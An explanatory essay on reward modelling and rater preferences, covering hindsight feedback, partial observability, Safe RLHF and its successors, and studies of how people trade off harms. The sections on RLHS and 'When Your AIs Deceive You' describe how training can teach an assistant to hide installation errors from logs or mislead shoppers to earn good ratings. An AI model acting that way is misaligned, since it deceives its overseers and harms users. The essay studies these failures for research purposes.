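Suppose one rater thinks the health assistant's direct answer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an injury of size 10. Another thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an injury of size 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, size here means how far the injury leaves the user below quick relief, which has value 3. If $q$ is the probability a rater believes and $S$ is the size, the direct answer is worth

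$$3(1-q)+q(3-S)=3-qS.$$

For both raters $qS$ is 0.1, so both value the direct answer at 2.9 and the cautious one at 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of 1, each picks the direct answer 87% of the time. Collecting more of these comparisons doesn't help separate probability from severity, because the choices would stay the same if every injury were ten times as severe and every believed probability a tenth as high.

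The difference appears when the risk changes. Suppose the assistant knows that a user with kidney disease has a 1 in 20 chance of this injury. The direct answer is then worth 2.5 by the first rater's values and is still the better one, but it is worth −2 by the second rater's values.

Beliefs and values also call for different treatment. If the real risk for most users is 1 in 1,000, the first rater is wrong about a fact and could learn the real risk from a leaflet. Her view of how bad the injury is isn't a factual mistake, and other people may reasonably disagree with it. A developer who assumes this rater knows the real risk will overestimate how bad she thinks the injury is by a factor of ten.

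### Data that would separate the two

The developer can tell raters the probability of harm, as in a standard gamble. Stating a probability of 1 in 1,000 barely helps, since the two raters would pick the direct answer 88% and 87% of the time. At 1 in 50, they would pick it 86% and 50% of the time. Stating the probability works only if raters believe the figure and use it in place of their own estimate, and the developer still has to allow for probability weighting.

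She can also ask raters how likely they think the injury is and divide the inferred product by their answer. Any error in the reported belief then carries over to the severity estimate. If the second rater says 1 in 500 but chooses as if the risk were 1 in 1,000, the estimated severity will be 50 instead of 100.

Asking raters to compare outcomes alone avoids probabilities. Suppose both raters place a broken wrist 50 units below quick relief. When asked which they would rather have, the first picks the injury and the second picks the broken wrist. This one question distinguishes the two raters, but it shows only whether each places the injury more or less than 50 units below quick relief.

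Finally, the developer can wait until the result is known and ask for a judgment then.

### Judging answers after the result is known

Hindsight is most useful when the answer itself shapes what the rater believes. An answer that leaves out the injury makes the risk seem smaller, so it looks better to her without being better. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary training rewards AI systems for this. A rater who judges an answer straight away reports its foresight value, the benefit she expects given what she believes after reading it. Its hindsight value is the expected benefit under a world model, a separate predictor of events that has no access to the conversation. The predictor may be inaccurate, but nothing the AI system writes can change the predicted benefit of a given choice.

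They tested the idea mainly in simulated shops. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask a chatbot which of three products has it. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product without the feature is worth −1. Buying the cheapest product with the feature is worth 1, and buying a more expensive one that has it is worth less.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared pairs of shops, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. It compared them either straight after choosing what to buy or, in the hindsight version, after being told whether its purchase had the feature. Training a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, on the immediate comparisons produced a chatbot with satisfaction ratings close to the maximum but an average utility of −0.71. Training it on the hindsight comparisons produced lower ratings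 but a higher average utility of 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, who each tried one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate comparisons, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the required feature. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

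| Measure | Immediate comparisons | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned products | 64% | 23% |

Before participants learned the result, they rated the two chatbots about equally, although one was making its users worse off than if they had bought nothing. The researchers had told each participant which feature to look for, and this didn't change between the ratings, so the drop of more than a point comes from what participants learned. Some of the drop may be annoyance at a misleading chatbot rather than disappointment with the product.

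The main weakness is that an AI model supplied the training comparisons. As a check, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The majority agreed with the model in all ten, which is reassuring, but ten scenarios is a small sample.

The shops also contained no rare harms, which raters judging in hindsight would seldom see. Suppose the direct answer's real injury risk is 1 in 1,000 and raters see one simulated result for each answer. In 999 cases out of 1,000, they compare quick relief with the cautious outcome, and in the remaining case they compare an injury with it. With a noise scale of 1, they pick the direct answer 88% of the time overall, whether the injury has size 10 or 100,000. If the injury had size 10,000, raters who judged in advance and knew the real risk would almost never pick the direct answer.

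So hindsight corrects the raters' beliefs, but it can also hide how severe a harm is if the developer uses the labels to score answers. She could instead train the reward model to score outcomes, then average those scores over many simulated results. The average would reflect how bad a severe injury is only if the outcome scores did, and pairwise choices between outcomes that are certain are a poor way to measure severity.

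Hindsight feedback also reflects only the outcomes the rater sees. One model that Liang and colleagues trained with hindsight told a customer that only a \$950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, although a \$770 one had them too, and the customer chose the more expensive one. A rater who learns only that the purchase has the required racks has no reason to rate the chatbot lower.

### A rater who sees only part of what happened

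*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of partial view. It assumes that a rater forms beliefs about what happened from what she can see, then chooses by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the value she expects from each option.

In their main example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that depends on them. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can install CUDA normally, so that the log records any error, or it can switch off error messages. The table uses one set of values from their analysis.

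| What happened | Value | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant stopped after the drivers | 1 | Drivers installed |
| Both installations worked | 11 | Both installed |
| CUDA failed and the log recorded it | −4 | Drivers installed, then an error |
| CUDA failed and the assistant hid it | −5 | Drivers installed |

The first and last rows produce the same log. Suppose the rater sees this log and thinks the two rows are equally likely. She then values the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5, which is better than the −4 she gives a visible failure.

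If the CUDA installation works half the time, running it normally is worth $0.5\times11+0.5\times(-4)=3.5$. Hiding errors is really worth 3, because a failure is then worth $-5$ instead of $-4$. But the rater thinks hiding errors is worth $0.5\times11+0.5\times(-2)=4.5$. With enough comparisons, a policy trained on her choices will hide its errors.

Her values are sound, since she considers a hidden failure the worst of the four results, but she underestimates how likely it is. If the assistant always tries the installation and always hides errors, a log that shows only the drivers always means a failure, yet she gives this a 50% chance. With these values, she would have to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before hiding errors stopped benefiting the assistant.

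But a rater can be too suspicious. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. A rater who is 90% sure that a drivers-only log hides a failure values that log at −4.4. She correctly values trying the installation openly at −2.5. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because she prefers a visible failure to an ambiguous log.

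Lang and colleagues prove that the developer could sometimes correct for all this if she knew the rater's beliefs exactly. The rater's choices reveal the value the rater places on each log, which is the average value of the histories that could have produced it, weighted by the rater's beliefs. If the values of those histories change but every average stays the same, the rater's choices also stay the same.

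A log that shows both programs installed could come from a normal installation or from one with error messages switched off. Both have a true value of 11. But if the rater thinks the two are equally likely, values of −9 for the normal installation and 31 for the silent one fit her choices just as well. A system trained on those values would switch off the messages. In simulations of four cases, taking the rater's beliefs into account led to the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the remaining case, the equal-odds example above, the policy still hid its errors.

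They also prove that when no such ambiguity exists, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This is less reassuring for rare harms, because confusing a belief of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 100 is an error of less than one percentage point but changes the inferred size of the injury tenfold.

### Good outcomes and good decisions

Even when the rater sees everything, the developer has to know what she is comparing. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters prefer the clip in which the system collects more reward. A rater might instead prefer the clip in which the system makes better decisions, whatever luck does afterwards. The usual measure of this is regret, the amount by which each action falls short of the best one available, added up over the segment:

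$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the expected total reward from situation $s_t$ if the system acts as well as possible from then on. $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected total reward from $s_t$ if the system takes action $a_t$ first and then acts as well as possible.

Suppose the injury has size 100 and a real probability of 1 in 1,000. A rater compares a user who was injured after receiving the direct answer with a user who received the cautious answer. A rater who judges by reward collected will prefer the cautious case, 1 to −97, but one who judges by regret will prefer the direct case, because the direct answer had the higher expected reward when the assistant gave it (2.9 against 1).

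A developer who misidentifies which comparison the rater is making can draw badly wrong conclusions about the rater's preferences. If the rater judges decisions and picks the direct case, a developer who thinks the rater is comparing results will infer that being injured is better than the cautious outcome. If the rater judges results and picks the cautious case, a developer who thinks the rater is comparing decisions will infer that the direct answer wasn't worth the risk. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the developer would conclude that the injury has a size of 2,000 or more, at least 20 times the rater's own figure.

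Knox and colleagues compared the two accounts in 2022. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports that regret predicted people's choices better than reward collected did, and led to learned rewards closer to what people wanted. But those tests used environments in which chance played no part. In such environments, regret makes the same predictions as a rule that adds the reward collected to the change in the system's prospects. Unlike regret, that rule counts bad luck against the system, so the 2022 results can't show whether raters forgive a good decision that ends badly.

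Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make raters fit the assumed model. Participants learned the rules and rewards of a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a map, then compared pairs of short paths. Some groups received help or instructions that favoured one of the two accounts, while a control group did not.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards reward collected | Shift towards regret |
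|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure for each path | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Significant but small | Slight, not significant |

Showing people the figures is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Teaching people to calculate regret is more realistic, but the researchers suspect that learning this and then a new game tired them out.

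The easiest change is to reword the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random tunnels, the decision-making question had no significant effect. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people count both rewards and prospects, but it moved their choices significantly closer to regret.

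Most of these groups were very small, and the significance tests treat each choice as an observation, so ten people making 50 choices each count as 500 observations. The experiments give stronger evidence that instructions can change what raters compare than that any particular wording will work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the accounts largely coincide when a language model gives a single answer. The distinction matters more for longer tasks, where a sensible early step can still lead to a bad outcome.

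### Asking experts and the public about AI risks

Surveys about AI raise the same difficulty, since people may worry about a risk because it seems likely or because it seems terrible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, conducted in late 2025. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read each other's responses and can revise their own.

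For each risk, the experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were over the next five years. The five levels ran from negligible to catastrophic and had fixed definitions. For example, "substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or a comparable loss of another kind, and "catastrophic" harm could mean more than a million deaths. If AI developers and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic safety measures, only five risks stayed above 10%. Because the definitions were the same in both scenarios, the difference reflects how much the experts think the measures would lower the chance of catastrophic harm, not how bad they think that harm would be.

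The study's severity ranking is harder to interpret because it combines likelihood with severity. Each risk's score is an average of severity levels numbered 1 to 5, weighted by the probabilities the experts gave them. Two risks tied for the highest score, 3.49. One was AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and the other was competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second, although the margins of error overlap.

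Risks with equal scores could differ by much more. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. The first would cause at most 99 casualties, while the second would cause more than 500,000 deaths on average if the catastrophic harm took the form of deaths. The levels also cover several kinds of harm, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different kinds when rating the same risk.

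The experts also rated their overall concern about each risk. This rating helps show what experts want people to pay attention to, but it can't be broken down into likelihood and severity. An expert might be very concerned about people relying too much on AI because she expects it to affect almost everyone, even if she thinks the harm to each person is small. Or she might think the problem is unlikely to become serious but worry that nobody is working on it.

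In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues used pairwise comparisons of 20 hopes and 20 fears drawn from interviews with people on *Time* magazine's list of influential figures in AI. A sample of 330 Americans, representative by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, saw ten random pairs each. A pair could contain two hopes, two fears or one of each. Participants imagined a future ten years away and answered "What do you wish we spent the money on?"

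Forty items make 780 possible pairs, so the 3,300 comparisons average about four per pair. That can support an overall ranking, but it gives little idea of how strongly people prefer one particular item to another. Moreira and colleagues chose pairs partly because comparing two items takes less effort than rating a long list.

Answers to the question about money depend not only on likelihood and severity but also on how much the spending would help. Suppose a participant gives the loss of control over AI a severity of 1,000 and a 10% chance, and widespread job losses a severity of 10 and an 80% chance. Her expected harm is 100 from the first and 8 from the second. If she thinks the money would cut the chance of losing control only to 9.9%, spending it there would prevent 1 unit of expected harm. If she thinks it would cut the chance of job losses to 50%, spending it there would prevent 3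 units. She should then spend the money on jobs, although she expects far more harm from the loss of control. Asking her which outcome would be worse if it happened and which is more likely to happen would reveal this. She would answer loss of control to the first question and job losses to the second.

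## Trading one kind of harm against another

A rater can know exactly how likely each harm is and still struggle to choose, because answers often differ in the kind of harm they risk. For example, a man asks a health assistant which painkiller to give his father. The assistant also advises the father and knows he takes a blood thinner that he has not told his son about. A fast-acting painkiller could cause a serious bleed when combined with the blood thinner. The assistant can give general advice with the usual warnings, disclose the blood thinner and suggest a slower painkiller, or lie that the manufacturer has recalled the faster one.

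| Answer | Chance of a bleed, per 10,000 | Private facts revealed | False statements | Extra hours of pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Lie | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The columns stand for injury, privacy loss, deception and unhelpfulness. No answer is best on all four, so a rater needs some way to combine them.

### Weights, thresholds and priorities

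One way is a weighted sum. The rater multiplies the amount $h_i$ of each harm by a weight $w_i$ and prefers the answer with the smallest total,

$$\sum_i w_i h_i.$$

If she gives a weight of 10 to each 1 in 10,000 chance of a bleed, 25 to a revealed fact, 50 to a false statement and 1 to an hour of pain, the totals are 30 for general advice, 37 for disclosure and 58 for the lie. The ratio of two weights is how much of one harm she counts as equal to one unit of the other. A bleed that is certain to happen has a weight of 100,000 on this scale, so she counts it as equal to 4,000 revealed facts.

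With a threshold, she rejects every answer whose risk is above some limit and chooses the most helpful of the rest. If the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bleed, she rejects general advice and chooses disclosure over the lie because it leads to less pain.

With a strict priority, she ranks the kinds of harm and compares answers on the most important kind. She considers the next kind only if the answers tie. If she ranks injury first, she picks the answer with the lie.

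| Rule | Answer it selects | What a single score needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | General advice | A fixed weight for each harm |
| Threshold | Disclosure | A sudden drop at the limit |
| Strict priority | Lie | A weight on injury that no amount of other harm can outweigh |

A single score can reproduce any ranking of these three answers, but it may misrank new ones. Any weight above 31 for each 1 in 10,000 chance of a bleed puts the lie ahead of disclosure. But with a weight of 32, an answer with no risk and 200 hours of pain loses to disclosure, even though a strict priority on avoiding injury would rank it higher. A larger weight would correct that case, but the same error would return with a longer period of pain. If the developer knows the smallest difference in risk and the largest possible amount of every other harm, some finite weight will preserve the priority. If the harms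 can vary continuously, no score can represent it, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s.

A threshold is easier to score when it applies to each answer separately, but it often applies to the whole policy, for example as a limit of 1 bleed per 10,000 conversations on average. The assistant could stay within that limit by giving general advice, which has a risk of 3 in 10,000, to a third of users if everyone else got an answer with no risk. Whether an answer is acceptable then depends on what the assistant tells other users, and a score for one answer doesn't reflect that.

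### A cycle among three options

People who put avoiding injury first may still ignore differences in risk that seem too small to matter. For example, a rater might ignore a difference of 1 in 10,000 and choose the answer with less pain, but choose the answer with the lower risk of injury when the difference is larger.

| Answer | Chance of a bleed, per 10,000 | Hours of pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 |
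| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the risks are nearly the same and the pain is shorter in the option she prefers. But she prefers A to C, because C's risk is higher by 2 in 10,000. No score can match all three preferences, since it would need $r_B>r_A$, $r_C>r_B$ and $r_A>r_C$.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to her choices still produces scores. If she makes each of these choices 90% of the time and compares every pair 100 times, each answer wins 100 of its 200 comparisons. The three scores come out equal, so the model gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen, and a developer would take her to be indifferent.

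The result is worse if she rarely sees A and C together. With 100 comparisons for each of the other pairs and only 10 for A and C, the fitted scores are about −1.48 for A, 0 for B and 1.48 for C. The model predicts that she would choose C over A 95% of the time, but she actually chooses A 90% of the time. A policy trained on these scores would favour C, the riskiest answer, because she accepted the smaller steps from A to B and from B to C.

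### A separate model for harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, proposed keeping helpfulness and harm separate until the last stage of training. Their crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A worker could therefore rate a detailed reply to a dangerous question as more helpful without deciding whether its helpfulness justified the danger.

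The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harm comparisons train a cost model $C$, which gives higher numbers to more harmful answers. For each comparison its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one. The label $s$ is $+1$ for an answer the crowdworkers marked harmful and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

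Dai and colleagues explain the labels as comparisons with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary of safety and has a cost of zero. An answer labeled harmful "wins" against this imaginary one. The labels therefore give the zero point a meaning, whereas in an ordinary reward model it is only a convention.

The size of the cost has no such anchor. A cost of 3 corresponds to a 95% chance that a crowdworker labels the answer harmful, and a cost of 6 to a 99.8% chance. Like the scores of an ordinary reward model, the cost therefore measures how much people agree, not how severe the harm is.

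Dai and colleagues would have liked to maximise the average reward while keeping every answer's cost at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so they limit the average cost instead. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big],$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward of the policy with parameters $\theta$. $J_C$ is its average cost plus a constant that the developer chooses, and the limit is $J_C\le 0$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the exchange rate between the two scores, because the policy gives up $\lambda$ units of helpfulness to avoid one unit of cost.

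Nobody sets $\lambda$ directly. It works like a pollution tax that a government raises until emissions fall to a target. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to multimodal models, gives the update rule

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k),$$

in which $\alpha$ sets the size of the steps. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, an average cost 2 units above the limit raises $\lambda$ to 1.22, and an average 2 units below it lowers $\lambda$ to 0.82.

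The raters rank the answers and judge which are safe, but they don't say how much help they would give up to prevent a given harm. The exchange rate $\lambda$ instead follows from their judgments, the limit the developer sets on average cost, and the prompts used in training. If the developer adds dangerous prompts, the average cost rises, $\lambda$ rises with it, and the policy becomes more cautious on all prompts.

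A limit on the average cost also allows safe answers to offset a dangerous one. If a tenth of a policy's answers have a cost of 8 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is −0.1 and the policy passes. And because one cost model covers all 14 categories, the weight of a privacy breach relative to an injury is only implicit in $C$, and it has every problem that a Bradley–Terry score has.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to a 7-billion-parameter model and report that this made the model more helpful and less harmful, as judged by human evaluators. The method became the standard starting point for later work.

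### Stricter limits and graded severity

Several successors change the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the plain average with a guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, so it could catch the policy whose average is safe even though a tenth of its answers are dangerous. SafeDPO keeps a safety constraint but trains the policy directly, as direct preference optimisation does. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and sets the tradeoff between reward and cost when the model writes its answer.

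Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to learning costs from comparisons at all. If two answers are both harmless, the comparison still forces the cost model to give one a higher cost, which they argue can push a harmless answer's cost above zero, where it counts as harmful. They reason that $k$ answers to a prompt yield $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels, so the comparisons outweigh the labels.

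This count does not match the loss above, which has two label terms for every comparison, so five answers give 10 comparisons and 20 label terms. When a safe answer's cost reaches zero and it is compared with a safe answer whose cost is below zero, its label term pushes its cost down harder than the comparison term pushes it up. But the observation that the older cost model misjudges safe answers is convincing on its own. That model scored the advice "call a locksmith or wait" as unsafe, apparently because the text mentioned picking a lock.

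Their own cost model learns from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and agrees with human judgments about 92% of the time. They also replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty,

$$J_R(\theta)-\lambda\max\big(J_C(\theta),0\big),$$

where $J_C$ is now the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. If helpfulness scores run from 0 to 10 and $\lambda$ is 100, exceeding the limit by 0.1 costs 10 points, as much as a policy could ever gain by it. Pandit and colleagues describe harmlessness as non-negotiable under this rule. The penalty is finite, though, and they use a moderate value in practice, so the rule still has an exchange rate. It is zero below the limit and $\lambda$ above it. Nor do labels with two values say anything about severity.

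OpenAI's approach does grade severity. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety policy allows, where earlier models had learned to either comply or refuse. The reward is a product,

$$r=h\times s.$$

Helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ both lie between 0 and 1. A fully compliant answer has $s=1$, a severe violation has $s=0$, and a minor violation falls in between. A safe refusal that points the user to a good alternative can also have a high $h$.

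Multiplying helpfulness by safety makes the exchange rate between them depend on an answer's current scores. A given drop in safety removes more reward from a very helpful answer than from an unhelpful one. At $s=0$ the rule resembles a strict priority on safety, since no amount of help earns any reward. For minor violations, though, it can favor the less safe answer: a complete answer with $s=0.5$ gets 0.5, while a perfectly safe redirection with $h=0.4$ gets 0.4. The scale also stops at zero, so a severe violation and a catastrophic one get the same reward.

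Yuan and colleagues tested whether the remaining failures were less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an AI grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% of the unsafe answers from o3, an older model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. The grader's scale combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is, so the difference could reflect either. GPT-5 and o3 also differ in much more than their safety training, so a comparison of two models that differed only in that training gives cleaner evidence. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged 33% fewer answers clearly unsafe with the new method and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons, against 30% for the old one.

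In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) build severity into the training data. A language model lists subtypes of a harm, such as images of severed body parts within the category of violence, and sorts them from most to least severe. Another step produces guidelines that forbid only the worst subtype, then the worst two, and so on. The reward model learns to score the same answer differently under a stricter and a looser guideline. The team kept only pairs of guidelines that passed a statistical test. It checked 100 of these pairs by hand and found that 85% were in the intended order.

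The resulting order is finer than a binary label, but no rater chose it. It also ranks subtypes only within one category, so it does not show whether a mild threat is worse than a serious breach of privacy, or by how much.

### When a priority disappears in training

A developer who believes in a strict priority could build it into the labels. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried this as a baseline in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. Their labels favoured the more helpful answer if both were safe, and the less harmful one otherwise. They trained language models on these labels with direct preference optimisation.

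The models were not especially safe. With GPT-4o judging harmlessness, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 6.5, while the same model trained with Safe RLHF scored 8.4. Two other base models showed the same pattern. However, a separate tool that detects toxic language rated the safety-first version slightly better, and the two training algorithms differ in other ways. Still, one would expect this result from comparisons that record only which response was preferred. The labels don't show whether safety or helpfulness decided a comparison, so the training algorithm treats both kinds of comparison as equally important.

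The paper's method lets a user set the exchange rate after training. The team trains one model to be helpful and another to be unhelpful, then subtracts the second model's parameters from the first's. It does the same for harmlessness. The user can then add the two differences to the base model in any proportion. This is convenient, but she has to choose the proportions by looking at how the model behaves, because they aren't measured in units of harm.

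### Rules that people use for kidneys

All these methods assume some rule for combining harms. To find out which rules people use, several researchers have studied hypothetical choices about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. The patients differ in features such as the years of life they would gain, the number of people who depend on them, and the time they have waited.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, start from interviews in which people described shortcuts. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted how many features favoured each patient and ignored the size of the differences. The model that Cousins and colleagues propose first transforms each feature $x^{(i)}$ with a learned rule $g_i$, such as a threshold, and then adds the results up inside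 a Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i g_i\big(x_A^{(i)}\big)-\sum_i g_i\big(x_B^{(i)}\big)\Big).$$

One feature can also change the rule a person applies to another. Researchers fitted a separate model to each of 15 people in one study and 40 in a second, training it on 70% of that person's choices and testing it on the rest.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
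|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The learned rules predict real people's choices no better than logistic regression, which gives each feature a constant weight. They do predict better for simulated people whom the researchers programmed to use shortcuts.

The learned rules are more informative about how a person decides. For one participant, having any dependents mattered much more than having a second one, and the years a patient would gain counted only if the patient had no dependents, so this person had no fixed exchange rate between years of life and dependents. A model with constant weights would have hidden this while predicting nearly as well (76%, against 78% for the learned rules).

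The model still gives each patient a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences, which can arise when people choose the patient who is ahead on more features. With three features, patient X can be ahead of Y on two, Y ahead of Z on two, and Z ahead of X on two. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real choices sometimes violate their assumptions, and present the model as closer to how people would ideally like to decide.

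Part of what looks like a complicated rule may be inconsistency in people's answers. The data came from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which participants answered questions about the same patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The 52 participants in the larger study gave the same answer more than 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the choice, but departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on controversial pairs. Only five of them never changed an answer.

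Carelessness alone doesn't explain this inconsistency, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They also changed their minds more often when the fitted model gave the two patients similar scores, which supports the Bradley–Terry assumption that people are least consistent when choosing between options of nearly equal value.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session of 60 choices. For an average participant, logistic models from two sessions agreed on 83% of all possible pairs. As a benchmark, the researchers generated perfectly consistent choices from a strict priority, in which waiting time came first, then dependents, then years gained, and so on. Models trained on these choices agreed only 89% of the time. More than half of the apparent change between sessions could therefore come from fitting a model to too few choices.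 Sixty comparisons were also not enough to recover a strict priority, even when every choice followed it.

A larger study by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time. Answers were most consistent when one patient was ahead on seven of eight features, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided. The most informative comparisons are therefore among the least reliable, because only choices that involve real tradeoffs reveal exchange rates.

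Some participants used fewer features as the sessions went on, which could reflect either a considered view or fatigue. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer cannot tell which from the choices alone, but needs to know before deciding whether to follow the earlier or later answers.

### Anchoring a scale of harms

Public health researchers have compared unlike harms on a much larger scale. The Global Burden of Disease study adds up the healthy life that people lose to every major illness and injury. This requires a disability weight for each condition, from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss equivalent to death.

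In 2012 Joshua Salomon and colleagues published weights for 220 health states, based on answers from about 30,000 respondents in five countries and an online survey. Most questions were pairwise comparisons, in which respondents read short descriptions of two people and said which was healthier. The 220 states form 24,090 possible pairs, so the team needed a statistical model to combine the answers. They used one in Thurstone's tradition, based on the normal curve.

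These comparisons put the states in order and estimated the distances between them, but did not show how far any state was from death. Some online respondents therefore compared two health programmes, one that prevented 1,000 deaths and another that prevented a larger number of cases of a lasting illness. If a respondent finds 1,000 deaths equivalent to 5,000 cases, the illness has a weight of $1{,}000/5{,}000=0.2$. The team used these answers to convert the whole scale to weights of this kind.

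Combining many easy comparisons with a few harder questions is attractive for AI training. A developer could have raters compare hundreds of descriptions of harm in pairs, then ask how many privacy breaches of a given kind would be as bad as one serious injury. Answers to the harder questions set the exchange rates between harms. They also show whether equal steps on the comparison scale are equal steps in harm, which the developer would otherwise have to assume.

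The weights depend heavily on what the descriptions mention. For revised weights published in 2015, Salomon and colleagues added new respondents from four European countries and rewrote the description of complete hearing loss to include difficulty communicating and its emotional effects. The weight for complete hearing loss was several times higher than before. A rater who compares "a privacy breach" with "an injury" has even less information about each harm than those descriptions gave.

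### Forced choices in the Moral Machine

Salomon's respondents had to say which of two people was healthier, and usually one of them was. This format is more troublesome when people may not want to rank the options at all. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018, visitors made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Overall, they preferred to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, and they had weaker preferences about matters such as social status.

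The Moral Machine website did not let visitors answer that a self-driving car should treat two people equally. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that forced choices gave results like the Moral Machine's, but that when people could choose equal treatment, most did so for characteristics such as gender and social status.

Forcing people to choose can hide a majority preference for equal treatment. Suppose 80% of people want equal treatment, 15% want to spare a doctor over a cleaner, and 5% want the reverse. If the 80% have to choose and most lean slightly towards the doctor, the doctor could win up to 95% of comparisons. If people can also choose equal treatment, a developer still has to decide how to count those who do. Dropping them leaves a 75% majority for the doctor and a score gap of 1.10. Counting each as half a vote for either side gives the doctor 55% and a gap of 0.20.

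Equal treatment is also ambiguous. It may mean that the two lives have an exchange rate of exactly one, or that nobody should use such a rate to decide.

### Whether every harm has an exchange rate

People sometimes refuse to give an exchange rate between two harms because they think none exists. They may believe that no number of shorter waits could justify lying to a dying patient, or that privacy and pain are too different to measure against each other. Philosophers call such harms incommensurable.

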